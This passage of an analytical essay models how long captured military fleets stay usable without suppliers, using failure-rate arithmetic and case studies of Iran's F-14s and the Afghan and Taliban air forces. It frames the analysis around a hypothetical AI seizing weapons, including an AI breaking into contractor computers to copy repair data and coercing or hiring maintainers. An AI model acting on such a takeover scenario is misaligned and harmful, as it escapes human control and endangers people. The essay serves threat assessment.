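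The military also depends on contractors for knowledge. According to officials and maintainers GAO interviewed, F-35 mechanics can't repair significant corrosion without contractor support because they lack the technical data. An AI may be able to solve this problem more easily than a shortage of canopies. If it could get into a company's computers, it could copy the repair instructions and give them to its mechanics. The mechanics would still need the materials, the tools and some practice.

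An AI that captured a neglected fleet would need years to restore it, even if every supplier cooperated. The F-35 office, which still has its suppliers, aims for an 80 percent mission-capable rate by 2030 and wants $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend through 2031. Its officials expected performance to get worse before it got better.

### Fuel and ammunition run out first, or breakdowns do

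Two things limit how long a fleet can operate without support. It uses up its stocks, and its machines break.

Days of supply, the stock of an item divided by the amount used each day, measures how long the stock will last. A weapon stays usable until the first input that its owner can't replace runs out. Suppose a captured drone base has 60,000 gallons of fuel and its Reapers use 6,000 gallons a day, enough to fill about ten of them. The fuel will last ten days. If the base also has 40 missiles and fires eight a day, it can make strikes for only five days, although its drones can still fly surveillance for five more. Real rates of fire vary enormously from war to war. An encryption code that expires on the third day would end remote flights before the missiles or fuel ran out, unless the drones can fly without it.

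For breakdowns, let *n* be the number of working aircraft at the start. Each flies *h* hours a day and has *f* grounding failures per flight hour, meaning faults that keep it out of use until somebody repairs it. Each day a fraction *fh* of the remaining aircraft breaks. If nobody repairs them, about *n* × e^(−*fht*) still work after *t* days.

Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 100 aircraft, each flying two hours a day, with one grounding failure per 20 flight hours. The daily failure rate per aircraft, *fh*, is then 2/20, or 0.1. About ten aircraft fail on the first day, nine on the second, and fewer each day as the fleet shrinks. Half the fleet is out of use when e^(−0.1*t*) equals one half, at *t* = ln 2 / 0.1, or about 7 days.

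The fleet would fail sooner if its owner kept total flying hours constant as aircraft broke down. At 200 flight hours a day, ten aircraft would break every day, and half the fleet would be gone in five days. The fleet would remain useful for much longer to an owner who needed only five working aircraft than to one who needed fifty. If each surviving aircraft still flew two hours a day, the fleet would take about 30 days to fall from 100 to five.

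### Mechanics matter more than new parts

Now suppose the mechanics stay but no new parts arrive, so they repair each newly broken aircraft by cannibalizing one already grounded.

If each aircraft has *m* types of part, all equally likely to fail, and mechanics can move any part to any other aircraft at once, cannibalization lets the fleet absorb *m* times as many failures. The formula becomes *n* × e^(−*fht*/*m*). With 20 types, it takes about 1,000 failures to break 50 parts of each type, which leaves enough working parts for 50 complete aircraft. Without cannibalization, 50 failures would ground half the fleet. In the example, half the aircraft are out of use after about 139 days instead of 7.

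Neither case includes new parts, so the difference between those two figures comes entirely from the mechanics. They would start with about ten failures a day, and for each one they would have to take a working part from the donor aircraft, swap it for the failed part in the other aircraft and test it. Even a large stock of spare parts would not help an owner who had lost the people able to do this work. In this example, the fleet would last months without new parts but only about a week without mechanics.

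The 139 days is an upper limit for this example, though, and several of the assumptions behind it are generous.

The most doubtful assumption is that all parts fail equally often. If they don't, the number of part types hardly matters, and the fleet is limited by the share of failures that come from the part that fails most often. If that share is *s*, the exponent becomes *fhts*. If the canopy caused 20 percent of failures, half the fleet would be out of use after about 35 days, even though the grounded aircraft would still have plenty of working radios and pumps.

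A fault that the available mechanics can't fix has the same effect as a scarce part. If one failure in ten involves corrosion or structural damage that only a contractor can repair, half the fleet is out of service in about 69 days, even when the mechanics repair every other failure.

Chance also shortens the time, because failures never fall exactly evenly across 20 part types and the first type to run short sets the limit. A rough calculation suggests that this cuts 139 days to roughly 110.

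The model also assumes that the aircraft are identical and at one base. The F-35 has three versions and several equipment configurations, and these can need different parts. A hundred fighters at five bases would behave more like five small fleets, unless the owner had transport to move parts between them. The model also leaves out enemy fire and the parts that mechanics sometimes break while removing them.

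Other assumptions understate how long the fleet could keep flying. Mechanics can fix many faults by cleaning, adjusting or tightening parts rather than replacing them. A base would also have some spares. Pilots, or an AI acting in their place, could ignore warnings that would ground an aircraft in peacetime, particularly if nobody was aboard and the owner did not mind losing it.

### Real flying rates and an uncertain failure rate

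Two hours a day is far more than most fighters fly. Breaking Defense (2023), citing CBO data, reported monthly flying hours per aircraft in the teens for the F-35A and F-22 and in the twenties for the older F-15E. According to CBO, F-16s in their 35th year flew an average of 161 hours a year. They were available only 54 percent of the time, so they averaged about 0.8 hours per available day.

At that pace, and still assuming one failure per 20 flight hours, half of the working F-16s would be out of use after about 17 days without repair. Ideal cannibalization across 20 part types would extend this to about 340 days. Both estimates use a real flying rate but an invented failure rate.

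CBO's figures can narrow down the failure rate but don't settle it. Of every 100 of these F-16s, an average of 54 are available each day and 46 are not, and together the 100 fly about 44 hours a day. If a broken aircraft stays out of use for an average of *D* days, then 46/*D* aircraft return to service each day. If the fleet is stable, the same number must fail each day, which works out at about one failure per *D* flight hours.

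If the average repair takes 20 days, including the wait for parts, the F-16 has about one failure per 19 flight hours, very close to the invented rate. Half of the working aircraft would be out of service 16 days after repairs stopped. If the average repair takes five days, failures are four times as frequent, and half would be out of service in four days. Both declines would probably take somewhat longer, because some of the 46 aircraft are in for planned overhauls, not because they broke.

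The same reasoning works for any stable fleet. If a share *A* of the fleet is usable on an average day and repairs take an average of *D* days, half of the usable aircraft fail within about 0.69 × *D* × *A* / (1 − *A*) days of the last repair. This is 4.3 × *D* days for the Reaper, with 86 percent usable, and 0.44 × *D* days for the F-35A, with 39 percent usable. If repairs to both took equally long, a Reaper fleet would last about ten times as long without support as an F-35A fleet.

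But F-35A and Reaper repairs probably don't take equally long. GAO's account of the F-35 largely describes waits for canopies, depots and contractors. If a grounded F-35A stayed out of use for 50 days on average and a grounded Reaper for five, half of either fleet would fail in about three weeks without repair. Waiting months for parts can give a fleet a very low mission-capable rate even if its aircraft rarely break, but once all repair stops, only how often they break affects how long the fleet lasts.

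The comparison is rough because the F-35A fleet is growing and its rate includes new aircraft that arrived without working software. Still, it shows that one can't infer from a readiness table how long an unsupported fleet would last. A low rate does indicate how many aircraft would work on a new owner's first day. It also indicates that many of the grounded aircraft may lack the same few parts, such as canopies, which would make cannibalizing them much less useful.

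Heavy use wears out a fleet faster than peacetime flying rates suggest. During the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, and bombers flew at least 18 missions of more than 30 hours each. Military Times' *Air, Space forces request over $24 billion for fiscal 2027 weapons sustainment* (2026) reports that the Air Force chief of staff told Congress the returning aircraft would need refurbishing. An owner without depots could fly this hard for a month only once, because it could not repair the worn-out aircraft afterward as a supported air force can.

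### Parking the fleet

In the invented example, a hundred aircraft with one failure per 20 flight hours can fly about 2,000 hours in total if nobody repairs them, which would keep one aircraft in the air continuously for 83 days. The owner can use those hours in a fortnight or spread them over a year, so parking the aircraft makes the fleet last longer without adding any flying.

Aircraft also become unusable through age and neglect, whether or not they fly. If this happens at a rate *c*, the number remaining is *n* × e^(−(*fh* + *c*)*t*). In the table, *c* is one aircraft in 500 per day, which is another invented figure, and no aircraft are repaired.

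| Flying per aircraft | Half out of use, ignoring storage damage | Half out of use, including it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours a day | 7 days | 7 days |
| 2 hours a week | 49 days | 43 days |
| 2 hours a month | 208 days | 130 days |
| None | Never | 347 days |

Storage damage barely affects a fleet that flies every day, but it determines how long aircraft that hardly fly stay usable. Mechanics can slow this damage considerably, so an AI holding aircraft in reserve would still need some people, though fewer than for daily flying.

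### What storage does to batteries, seals, engines and missiles

How fast a parked machine deteriorates depends on the climate and on how its last users prepared it. The US Air Force keeps most of its stored fighters in the Arizona desert, where dry air slows corrosion. Aircraft abandoned on a humid coast during a war would decay much faster.

Batteries are usually the first problem. Aircraft and vehicle batteries slowly lose their charge, and a lead-acid battery left flat for long suffers permanent damage. An owner with electricity can prevent this by keeping the batteries on charge, and replacements for ordinary vehicle batteries are easy to find. The lithium batteries in small drones lose capacity over years, faster when stored hot or fully charged. The drones themselves have few parts that can leak or seize up, so a fresh battery may be all they need.

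Rubber seals keep fuel and hydraulic fluid inside an aircraft, and regular use keeps the seals wet and moving. In a parked aircraft they can dry, harden and take on a permanent shape. The aircraft can then seem sound until someone starts it and the pressure opens a leak. A new seal is cheap, but fitting it may require a skilled mechanic to take apart the landing gear or a pump.

Moisture is the main threat to idle engines. The film of oil that protects bearings drains away or breaks down, and rust can then damage surfaces that have to be very smooth. Maintainers prevent this by running the engine from time to time, or by coating its insides with preservative oil, covering the openings and adding a drying agent. An engine treated this way can be stored for years. An engine left untreated for a long time may still start, but nobody could be confident that it would last the flight.

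Missiles are designed for long storage. Many are kept in sealed containers, and their batteries often produce no power until launch, so they do not run down on the shelf. The solid propellant still ages. The chemicals that slow its decomposition are gradually used up, and the propellant can crack or separate from its casing, which may make the motor burn unevenly or burst. Heat and repeated temperature changes speed this up. Cruise missiles also have a small jet engine, with its own fuel and seals, so they need more periodic maintenance than a simple rocket.

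Guided missiles commonly have a rated shelf life of a decade or more. The rating guarantees reliability for that period, and most missiles still work just after it ends. Armed forces often extend it after testing a sample, sometimes by taking missiles apart and sometimes by firing them. An AI without test equipment could test its stock only by launching part of it, and would otherwise have to guess how many missiles worked. If 2 percent of the working missiles failed each year, a figure invented for illustration, about 82 percent would still work after ten years. The launcher might well fail first, since it is often a vehicle or an aircraft with its own batteries, seals and engine.

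## Iran's American aircraft after 1979

Iran's large air force lost its American supplier after 1979 but kept its bases, its stock of parts and many of its people. In the 1970s the Shah, then an American ally, had bought several hundred American fighters, mostly F-4s and F-5s, which many other countries also flew. He then ordered 80 F-14 Tomcats, a far more complex fighter with movable wings, a powerful radar and a long-range missile called the Phoenix. The United States delivered 79 of them, with a maintenance package and ten years of spare parts, according to Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026).

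The Islamic Revolution overthrew the Shah in 1979, and more than 40,000 American military advisers left the country. Washington banned further arms sales in March and suspended all export licences in November, the military analyst Farzin Nadimi wrote in *Iran's Air Forces* (2005).

Iran's loss of its American supplier was close to a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers remove one factor and leave the others in place. But other factors changed too, because Iran's new rulers purged the air force and Iraq invaded in September 1980, starting a war that lasted eight years.

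### A wrong forecast and a slower decline

CIA analysts predicted in *Iran*, a May 1980 memorandum, that few if any of the F-14s would be airworthy after December. Ground crews were already stripping some F-14s to repair others. The analysts also warned that parking the aircraft would not preserve them, because disuse causes faults in complicated equipment.

The CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984) estimated that 30 of Iran's 76 F-14s, or about 40 percent, were operational when the war with Iraq began. Smithsonian magazine's *Persian Cats*, which draws on interviews with Iranian pilots, describes a worse start, with most of the F-14s grounded or lacking working radars. It also reports that about a dozen returned to service within days of the first clashes. No new supplier could have appeared that quickly, so neglect and missing personnel had probably kept some of them on the ground.

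The CIA's 1984 estimates for all three types were:

| Fighter | Held, Sept 1980 | Operational, Sept 1980 | Lost in the war | Held, July 1984 | Operational, July 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-14 | 76 | 30 | 6 | 70 | 15 |
| F-4 | 195 | 98 | 100 | 80 | 35 |
| F-5 | 175 | 105 | 90 | 80 | 20 |

Elsewhere in the same assessment, the analysts put the number of working F-14s at 10 to 15. An earlier CIA study, *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984), used satellite images and found 14 to 20 at the end of 1983.

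### Why the counts differ

Other estimates are much higher. Nadimi told Michigan Public that Iran kept 20 to 30 F-14s operational during the war. Smithsonian magazine reported that Iran first tried to keep about 60 in service, then cut back to 40 by 1984 and 25 by 1986.

Some of the gap comes from different definitions of "operational". In the CIA satellite study, it meant capable of flight. The later CIA assessment seems to have used a stricter standard. Its analysts counted 65 to 80 operational fighters of all types and mentioned a figure as high as 120, but thought many of the extra aircraft lacked the equipment or weapons for combat. An F-14 that could fly but had no working radar could be counted in the satellite study and left out of the later assessment.

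Satellites also can't see into hangars. The analysts assumed that any fighter they couldn't see was out of service, because they saw no sign of the activity that surrounds working aircraft. If Iran kept flyable F-14s under cover for emergencies, this method would miss them. But the Iranians parked stripped aircraft near runways, probably to make them look usable, which could make a count too high.

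The Iranian figures are also open to doubt. Smithsonian magazine noted that people in the air force repeatedly altered its wartime records for political, religious or personal reasons, and the pilots it interviewed were proud of what they had done. The CIA's numbers are probably a better guide to the trend because its analysts were trying to count the same fleet over several years. Nadimi's estimate is fairly close to the CIA's if it covers the whole war, including the early years when more aircraft worked.

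### How fast the fleet shrank

If a fleet falls from *N*₀ to *N* working aircraft in *t* years at a steady proportional rate, its half-life is *t* × ln 2 / ln(*N*₀/*N*). The CIA estimates for the F-14 are 3.8 years apart. A fall from 30 to 15 gives a half-life of 3.8 years, and a fall from 30 to 10 gives 2.4 years. These are six to ten times the 139 days in the earlier model of a fleet with mechanics but no new parts. But the aircraft in the model flew every day, and Iran had new parts in stock and began the war with 46 grounded F-14s to strip for parts.

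Combat caused some of the decline. If all six F-14s lost by 1984 were working at the time, breakdowns removed 9 of the 15 aircraft that left the working fleet, or 14 of 20 on the lower estimate. Without combat losses, the half-life would have been roughly 3.5 to 6.4 years.

The same correction matters much more for the F-4 and F-5, whose working numbers fell faster than the F-14's. Iran had 98 working F-4s in 1980 and lost 100 in the war, yet 35 worked in 1984. Iraq had done no significant damage to Iran's air bases, so most of the lost aircraft had probably been flying. If so, mechanics must have returned about 37 more F-4s to service than broke down. For the F-5, the net gain was about five aircraft, which is within the CIA's margin of error of about ten. Combat can explain the whole decline of both types, whereas the number of working F-14s fell mainly because aircraft broke down and were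 not repaired.

The purge makes the rate harder to interpret because much of its effect came before the first count, in September 1980. The CIA assessment put Iran's operational fighters at more than 400 under the Shah and 233 in that month. Taken literally, those figures mean that over 40 percent of the force stopped working in about a year and a half, before the war with Iraq began. That is a half-life of around two years. But the figure of more than 400 may cover all the Shah's fighters, not just the working ones.

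Smuggled parts and foreign mechanics bias the estimate in the other direction. A fleet that received neither would have shrunk faster than Iran's did.

The decline was also uneven. Satellite images showed slightly more working aircraft at the end of 1983 than earlier that year, although CIA analysts had expected fewer. They guessed that Iran had become better at cannibalizing aircraft for parts or was flying aircraft with some systems out of order.

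### Who kept the aircraft flying

Iran kept part of its American fleet flying through almost four years of war by stripping parts from grounded aircraft. By 1984 mechanics had taken parts from most of the more than 150 grounded fighters and, according to the CIA assessment, had nearly exhausted that supply. Shortages ranged from tyres to radar components.

The fleet also depended on people the new government distrusted. The CIA estimated that the purge removed more than a third of the 400 fully qualified fighter pilots before the war with Iraq, and that at least another third died in the war's first two years. One pilot, whom Smithsonian magazine called Javad, had been arrested at gunpoint by a close friend in front of his family. The government released him when Iraq invaded. Nadimi said that some purged F-14 pilots returned as instructors for new crews.

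Mechanics were just as important. Many had left with the Americans, and the new government jailed some of those who stayed. It forced others to stay in their jobs because nobody could replace their skills. Some stayed because there were few civilian jobs. About 120 foreign technicians, including Filipinos and Koreans, did or supervised difficult repairs.

The earlier worry about coerced mechanics was justified. CIA analysts reported that ground staff had sabotaged fighters, causing one F-5 to crash in 1982 and forcing several F-14s to make emergency landings. The analysts blamed much of the sabotage on technicians' jealousy of better-treated pilots, which predated the revolution. Some pilots became so afraid of their aircraft that they sought medical excuses not to fly.

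The government also rewarded air force personnel with land, cheap housing, fuel and scarce consumer goods, while clerics and political advisers watched them at every base. As many as 85 percent of the officers may have opposed the regime, but enough kept working that the force survived. An owner evidently doesn't need loyal maintainers to keep some aircraft flying, although disloyal ones make doing so more dangerous.

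Iran also preserved its aircraft by flying them less. Before the war with Iraq, F-4 and F-5 activity may have been only 10 to 20 percent of its level under the Shah. During the war, F-14s mostly guarded important sites such as the oil terminal on Khark Island. Ronald Bergquist, a former US Air Force officer who studied the air war, argued that both countries held back their fighters as deterrents because neither could count on replacing losses. Smithsonian magazine reported that one or two F-14s could make an Iraqi formation turn back, so even a small working fleet was of some use.

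### Smuggling and local manufacture

Iran bought what parts it could through brokers and front companies. Parts that only American weapons manufacturers made were the hardest to get, and in the early 1980s F-14 parts were almost impossible to get. Tyres and seats were easier. Iran re-registered its military Boeing 707s and 747s as civilian aircraft to get parts for them. Satellite images from the end of 1983 showed 12 working 747s and none out of service.

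The F-4 and F-5 were common aircraft, and StrategyPage's *Iran's Ramshackle Air Force* (2006) says that Iran could use its oil money to buy parts from whoever had them. Iran had also flown both types for more than ten years before the revolution, so it had more mechanics who knew them. Mechanics could do most F-5 work at the aircraft's own bases. The F-4 relied more on a central depot in Tehran, where a routine overhaul took four to six months, up from two or three before the war.

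Smuggling of F-14 parts went on for decades. In 1985 American authorities arrested eight people in an investigation into parts allegedly stolen from the aircraft carrier *Kitty Hawk*. In 1998 an Iranian-born American admitted trying to smuggle F-14 parts and received a five-year prison sentence.

The Pentagon was another possible source, because it sold surplus parts to the public. China Daily's *Iran gets army gear in Pentagon sale* (2007) reports the Pentagon as saying that, of roughly 76,000 parts for the F-14, 60 percent were general hardware such as nuts and bolts and about 10,000 were unique to the aircraft. Most F-14 parts were therefore not especially hard to find, although, as with the F-35, a shortage of a few scarce ones could still make an aircraft unusable.

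The US Navy retired its own F-14s in 2006, and the Pentagon had them cut up to keep their parts from reaching Iran. The Pentagon stopped selling F-14 parts in January 2007 and, according to Fox News' *Pentagon Expands Ban On Surplus F-14 Part Sales*, widened the ban to 163,000 types of component. GAO's *Sales of Sensitive Military Property to the Public* (2007) reports that about 1,400 items usable on the F-14 still went to public buyers in February because nobody had properly updated an automated list. The disposal agency tried to recover them, but some customers denied receiving theirs. It is unclear whether any reached Iran.

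Iranian industry took much longer to help. In 1984 a state company was still trying, with little success, to make engine parts for the F-4. By the last years of the war the air force had set up depot workshops at several bases, according to Nadimi. Its engineers drew plans of the parts they repaired so that they could make copies later. China helped set up production lines in return for access to Western equipment. With help from universities, factories and a foreign partner, Iran needed most of a decade to build part of the support it had lost.

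### The missiles gave out first

Iran had received 284 Phoenix missiles by late 1978, including ten for training. By 1984 the CIA estimated the stock at about 100, which suggests Iran had fired or lost well over half. Many of the rest barely worked because of poor storage, poor maintenance and missing parts. The missile also needed a coolant, and Iranian technicians couldn't repair faults in its guidance and firing systems.

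Smithsonian magazine reported that Iran suspended use of the Phoenix in 1986 because it had run out of the thermal batteries that power the missile after launch. Nadimi said Iran fired almost all its Phoenixes during the war. The accounts differ on how many were left, but by either one the F-14 lost its main weapon within about eight years of the last delivery, while some of the aircraft could still fly.

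Shorter-range missiles were scarce too. At the Bandar Abbas base, only 6 of 13 fighters had a full load of two Sparrows and two Sidewinders, and fewer than 30 of each missile were in stock, barely enough to load every aircraft once. Iran also lacked good weapons for attacking ships. In June 1984 an F-4 dropped nine bombs at a tanker in the Gulf, and all of them missed.

Iranian engineers found some substitutes. They adapted the American Hawk, a ground-launched air-defence missile, so that aircraft could fire it. They later developed the Fakour-90 from the Phoenix, according to 24h's *Tiêm kích F-14 Iran bất ngờ xuất hiện* (2026). But TWZ's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes* (2026) describes the results of Iran's replacement weapons as very mixed.

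### What Iran had to work with

Iran kept its F-14s in service with the help of oil money, foreign contacts and thousands of people already trained on American aircraft. Its mechanics could work at intact bases, and Iraq was not strong enough to destroy them. An AI might have similar advantages after a seizure of command, but almost none after a seizure of possession.

Iran's experience with Iraqi aircraft is closer to that second case. During the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein sent many of his aircraft to Iran to save them from American bombing, and Iran kept them. They included 24 French-built Mirage F1s, which came with no spare parts or maintenance equipment. In 2013 Iran announced that its technicians had spent 45,000 hours getting two of them to fly again, according to StrategyPage's *The Iranian Air Force Abides* (2015). At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 11 years of one person's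 labour for each aircraft. By then, Iran had been repairing aircraft without their makers' help for more than three decades.

Seven Su-25 attack aircraft that also came from Iraq fared better because technicians from Georgia helped keep them airworthy. Access to people who knew the aircraft also made a large difference for the F-14s.

The F-14 also needed no satellite link to fly, so Iran's experience can indicate how long a well-supported owner might keep old fighters in the air, but not how long a Reaper would stay usable.

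### The last F-14s

The Austrian aviation analyst Tom Cooper thought that about ten of Iran's F-14s were operational when the 2026 war began. That is close to the CIA's lower figure for 1984, so most of the loss came early and a small number stayed operational for decades. If the decline of the early 1980s had continued, even at its slower rate, Iran would have had less than one working F-14 by about 2000.

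The counts in between are less reliable. StrategyPage's *Iranian F-14s Fly Again* (2008) dismissed a 2002 claim of 25 operational aircraft, estimated that three could fly, and predicted that there would not be another flyover in Tehran. Less than three months later, F-14s flew over a military parade there. In 2025 Trench Art estimated that roughly four dozen F-14s survived and that about a dozen were usually active. Other recent estimates of how many can fly range from a handful to 25.

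On 8 March 2026 Israel announced that it had struck F-14s at Isfahan. The Aviationist's *Israeli Air Force Strikes Iranian F-14 Tomcat Fleet at Isfahan Air Base* (2026) says the base was believed to hold all of the F-14s still in service. TWZ examined Vantor satellite images taken the day after the announcement and found two, more likely three, destroyed F-14s, along with at least ten other wrecks that Vantor took to be Chinese-made F-7s. Two more F-14s visible in February had moved. The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* counts at least eight destroyed F-14s in Vantor's images, but may have included some of the other wrecks.

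Cooper told Michigan Public that some of the targets Israel had shown were "absolutely 100% wooden decoys", which had stood in the same places for years. A stripped F-14 would not move either, so this doesn't prove that they were wooden. Satellite images had already shown that at least two of the F-14s Israel hit in June 2025 had sat idle for some time. Whether the targets were decoys or stripped aircraft, destroying them would not have reduced the number of F-14s that could fly.

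Jennings (2026), in *US ‘Maverick Act' hints at final destruction of Iran's Tomcat fleet*, took an American bill to restore one retired F-14 to flight as a hint that Iran had none left. The bill is indirect evidence at best. In June, Iranian media showed what they presented as recent footage of an F-14 flying and landing, and Dnes.bg's *Могат ли остарелите F-14 на Иран да спрат американските ракети "Томахоук"?* later relayed a report of F-14s in an exercise. 24h noted that independent sources had not fully confirmed either Israel's claim to have destroyed the last of the fleet or the June footage.

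## Aircraft and vehicles captured in Afghanistan, Iraq and Ukraine

Iran's American aircraft declined over years, but Iran had its own mechanics and a large stock of parts. The Afghan Air Force had far less to fall back on when its American contractors left in 2021. About three months later, the Taliban captured what remained of its fleet.

### An air force that relied on contractors

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which Congress created to oversee US spending in the country, had warned about this dependence on contractors for years. SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022) is the public version of a classified audit that the Pentagon received in January 2021. The audit found that Afghans did 95 percent of the maintenance on the Mi-17, a Russian-made transport helicopter they had flown since the Soviet occupation, but that contractors did most of the work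 on every other type of aircraft.

The American command that trained the Afghan Air Force estimated in January 2021 that without contractors, none of the Afghan force's aircraft types could stay combat effective for more than "a few months". How long each type lasted would depend on the parts in stock, the skill of its Afghan mechanics and when the contractors left. Task & Purpose quoted the inspector general, John Sopko, giving the same estimate, and Stars and Stripes' *Afghan air force won’t be combat effective 'within months' if advisers leave* reported it from another inspector general's report. All three probably share one source, since Sopko attributed his estimate to the training command and the other report used almost the same words.

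The Afghan air force's staffing figures overstated its supply of qualified mechanics. In May 2020, 745 of its 770 maintenance posts were filled on paper. But a year earlier, Pentagon inspectors had found that about 1,100 of the 1,538 people listed in such posts on the payroll either lacked certification or were listed only for accounting reasons. Students on the basic mechanics' course also got only 600 hours of training, although contractors had modelled it on programmes of about 900. The rest was postponed to a centre in Kabul that opened late. Anyone who seized the air force and relied on the payroll to count its mechanics would have badly overestimated how long it could keep flying.

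Spare parts posed a similar problem. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) cites former Afghan officials who said that American-funded contractors controlled the computer system that tracked military supplies. Afghans had little access to it while the contractors were there and almost none after they left. Units in the field kept paper records that were not connected to the system, so a part could be in an Afghan depot without the people who needed it knowing.

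### The fall in readiness in June 2021

The number of contract aircraft mechanics in Afghanistan, excluding those who worked on the Mi-17, fell from 409 in April 2021 to 101 in June. SIGAR's July report to Congress gave the numbers by aircraft type and listed which types had met their readiness benchmarks for the quarter. The table combines both with the 2020 figures on who did the maintenance.

| Aircraft | Maintenance done by Afghans, March 2020 | Contract mechanics, April and June 2021 | Met benchmark, April–June 2021 |
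|---|---|---|---|
| Mi-17 transport helicopter | 95% | 66 in June | Yes |
| AC-208 armed light aircraft | 40% | 41 and 12, shared with C-208 | Yes |
| C-208 light transport | 40% | 41 and 12, shared with AC-208 | No |
| A-29 light attack aircraft | 30% or less | 39 and 3 | No |
| MD-530 attack helicopter | 30% or less | 106 and 26 | No |
| UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter | 30% or less | 198 and 56 | No |
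| C-130 transport | 30% or less | 25 and 4 | Yes |

Readiness fell for five of the seven aircraft types in June. The AC-208's rate dropped from 93 percent in April and May to 63 percent, and the Black Hawk's dropped from 77 to 39 percent. The A-29 and MD-530 missed their benchmarks, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watchdog* noted that both were important for attacking Taliban fighters.

The air force had only ten AC-208s, so the drop of 30 percentage points amounts to about three aircraft, and a few unlucky faults could account for much of it. The C-130's success is even weaker evidence, since Afghanistan had only three usable ones. The Black Hawk figures are better evidence because the country had 33 usable Black Hawks, including those in short-term maintenance.

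#### Contractors or heavier use

The contractors left during a Taliban offensive, when ground troops were asking for more air support. Either their departure or the extra demand could have reduced readiness, and SIGAR thought both had. According to the training command, every aircraft type was flying at least 25 percent past its recommended maintenance interval. But the air force's total flying hours were almost the same as in the previous quarter and lower than in the second half of 2020, so total flying had not increased enough to explain such a sharp fall in readiness.

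The earlier method for stable fleets, in which the ratio of unusable to usable aircraft equals the failure rate times the repair time, can roughly separate the two causes for the Black Hawk. The ratio rose about fivefold, from 23/77 (about 0.30) to 61/39 (about 1.56). The number of contract mechanics fell from 198 to 56, so if repairs slowed in proportion, they took about 3.5 times as long. Failures would then need to have been about 1.5 times as frequent to explain the rest of the increase.

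By this estimate, the loss of contractors caused most of the decline in usable aircraft. However, the fleet was not stable in June, and not every repair slows in proportion to the number of mechanics. Some of the remaining Black Hawk contractors stopped training Afghans and went back to fixing aircraft, which should have helped. But the contractors had moved almost all repairs to Kabul, so aircraft based elsewhere had to get there first. Battle damage and accidents also put aircraft out of action without adding to the flying hours.

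The two causes also made each other worse. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure* describes how, as some aircraft stopped flying, the others flew harder and went longer between services. The AC-208 may be an example, since its readiness fell even though it had more than the required number of qualified Afghan mechanics at every level.

The share of Black Hawks ready to fly halved in about a month, even though more than a quarter of their contract mechanics were still at work. That is roughly in line with the earlier estimates that half of a fleet's working aircraft would fail within a few weeks once repairs stopped. The Afghan officer's statement that 60 percent of the Black Hawks were grounded is close to the 61 percent implied by the June readiness rate. But 23 percent had been out of action before readiness fell, and the contractors' departure can't account for those.

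#### What the remaining mechanics could do

Aircraft availability might have fallen further. Once the contractors began to leave, Afghan mechanics came to work and attended classes more often, and the air force took formal responsibility for its equipment and supplies. The training command said these changes had delayed the low availability it had predicted. The Afghans had evidently relied on contractors partly out of habit.

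The Pentagon also planned to help from outside the country. Contractors would advise Afghan mechanics by video, and badly damaged aircraft would go abroad for repair. At the end of June, 25 helicopters were already abroad. Losey (2021) reported in *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* that Sopko doubted both methods. Sopko thought mechanics sometimes needed an expert beside them. He also noted that only about 30 percent of Afghans had electricity around the clock and was unsure how reliable the internet was at air force bases. An AI advising mechanics remotely would face the same difficulties, although it could give each mechanic its full attention.

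The government fell on 15 August, before the "few months" had clearly run out, so nobody found out how long the aircraft would have lasted. Gannon (2022), in *Watchdog warned of Afghan air force collapse ahead of U.S. pullout*, quoted Ata Mohammed Noor, a powerful warlord on the government's side, as saying that most of the planes were on the ground and out of ammunition. Noor had an interest in blaming poor equipment for the defeat, but his account suggests that ammunition supply and maintenance failed at the same time.

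Pilots flew 64 aircraft to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan to keep them from the Taliban. Cunningham and Windrem estimate that nearly a quarter of all Afghan military aircraft left. The pilots took many of the best aircraft, since only a working aircraft could make the trip. A former pilot told SIGAR that at least four A-29s crashed on the way out because of enemy fire or maintenance problems. Another pilot abandoned his MD-530 because it could not cross the mountains to Kabul.

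### The same aircraft under the Taliban

American troops disabled 78 aircraft at Kabul airport before leaving at the end of August 2021. The Pentagon classified its figures on aircraft elsewhere in Afghanistan, so it is not publicly known exactly what aircraft the Taliban started with. The Pentagon said most of the aircraft that had not been destroyed were not working. By March 2022, it acknowledged "minimal air activity".

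The Taliban's own accounts are hard to reconcile. One senior leader claimed that they had repaired half of the aircraft disabled at Kabul airport, which would be 39, while another official mentioned only six restored Black Hawks. Both could be right if the other 33 were of different types, but the Taliban had an obvious reason to exaggerate. An independent estimate put the number of working aircraft in the whole country at about 50 in 2023, less than a third of the 167 that had been usable in June 2021. This estimate cannot be used to check the repair claim because it is not limited to Kabul airport.

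The Taliban got help from people who had served their enemy. Their air force commander and former members of the old air force said that about 4,300 people had joined the new one. If accurate, that is roughly half of the old force. The US Defense Intelligence Agency said that pilots who joined needed jobs, regarded the Taliban as the most reliable employer in the country and reported no threats. Some may have felt unable to say otherwise, but many seem to have joined more for wages than out of loyalty. Much of the sceptical argument depends on maintainers refusing to serve an AI, and this evidence makes their willingness look less far-fetched.

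Only 33 of the 4,300 were pilots. A helicopter usually flies with two pilots, so the 33 could crew at most 16 at once. Even if 50 aircraft worked, most would have been parked at any given time, and the shortage of pilots probably helped preserve them.

Some of the aircraft kept flying for years. After an earthquake in Kunar province at the end of August 2025, four years after the last American troops left, Taliban helicopters carried injured people to hospital. But a Black Hawk crashed during training in Kabul in September 2022, killing three people, and an Mi-17 crashed in Ghor province in May 2024, killing one. The Taliban's defence ministry blamed technical problems in both cases. These crashes don't show whether the fleet was deteriorating, because supported air forces also have crashes and the Taliban do not publish their flying hours.

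#### Why low use helps

Judging by the old air force's record, light use could keep aircraft usable for much longer. In the spring of 2021 the force flew about 11,300 hours a quarter with 167 usable aircraft, or roughly 23 hours a month for each one. If the Black Hawks flew at that average rate, half of those that were ready were no longer ready after about 23 hours of flying each. At two hours a month, a helicopter would take nearly a year to fly that much.

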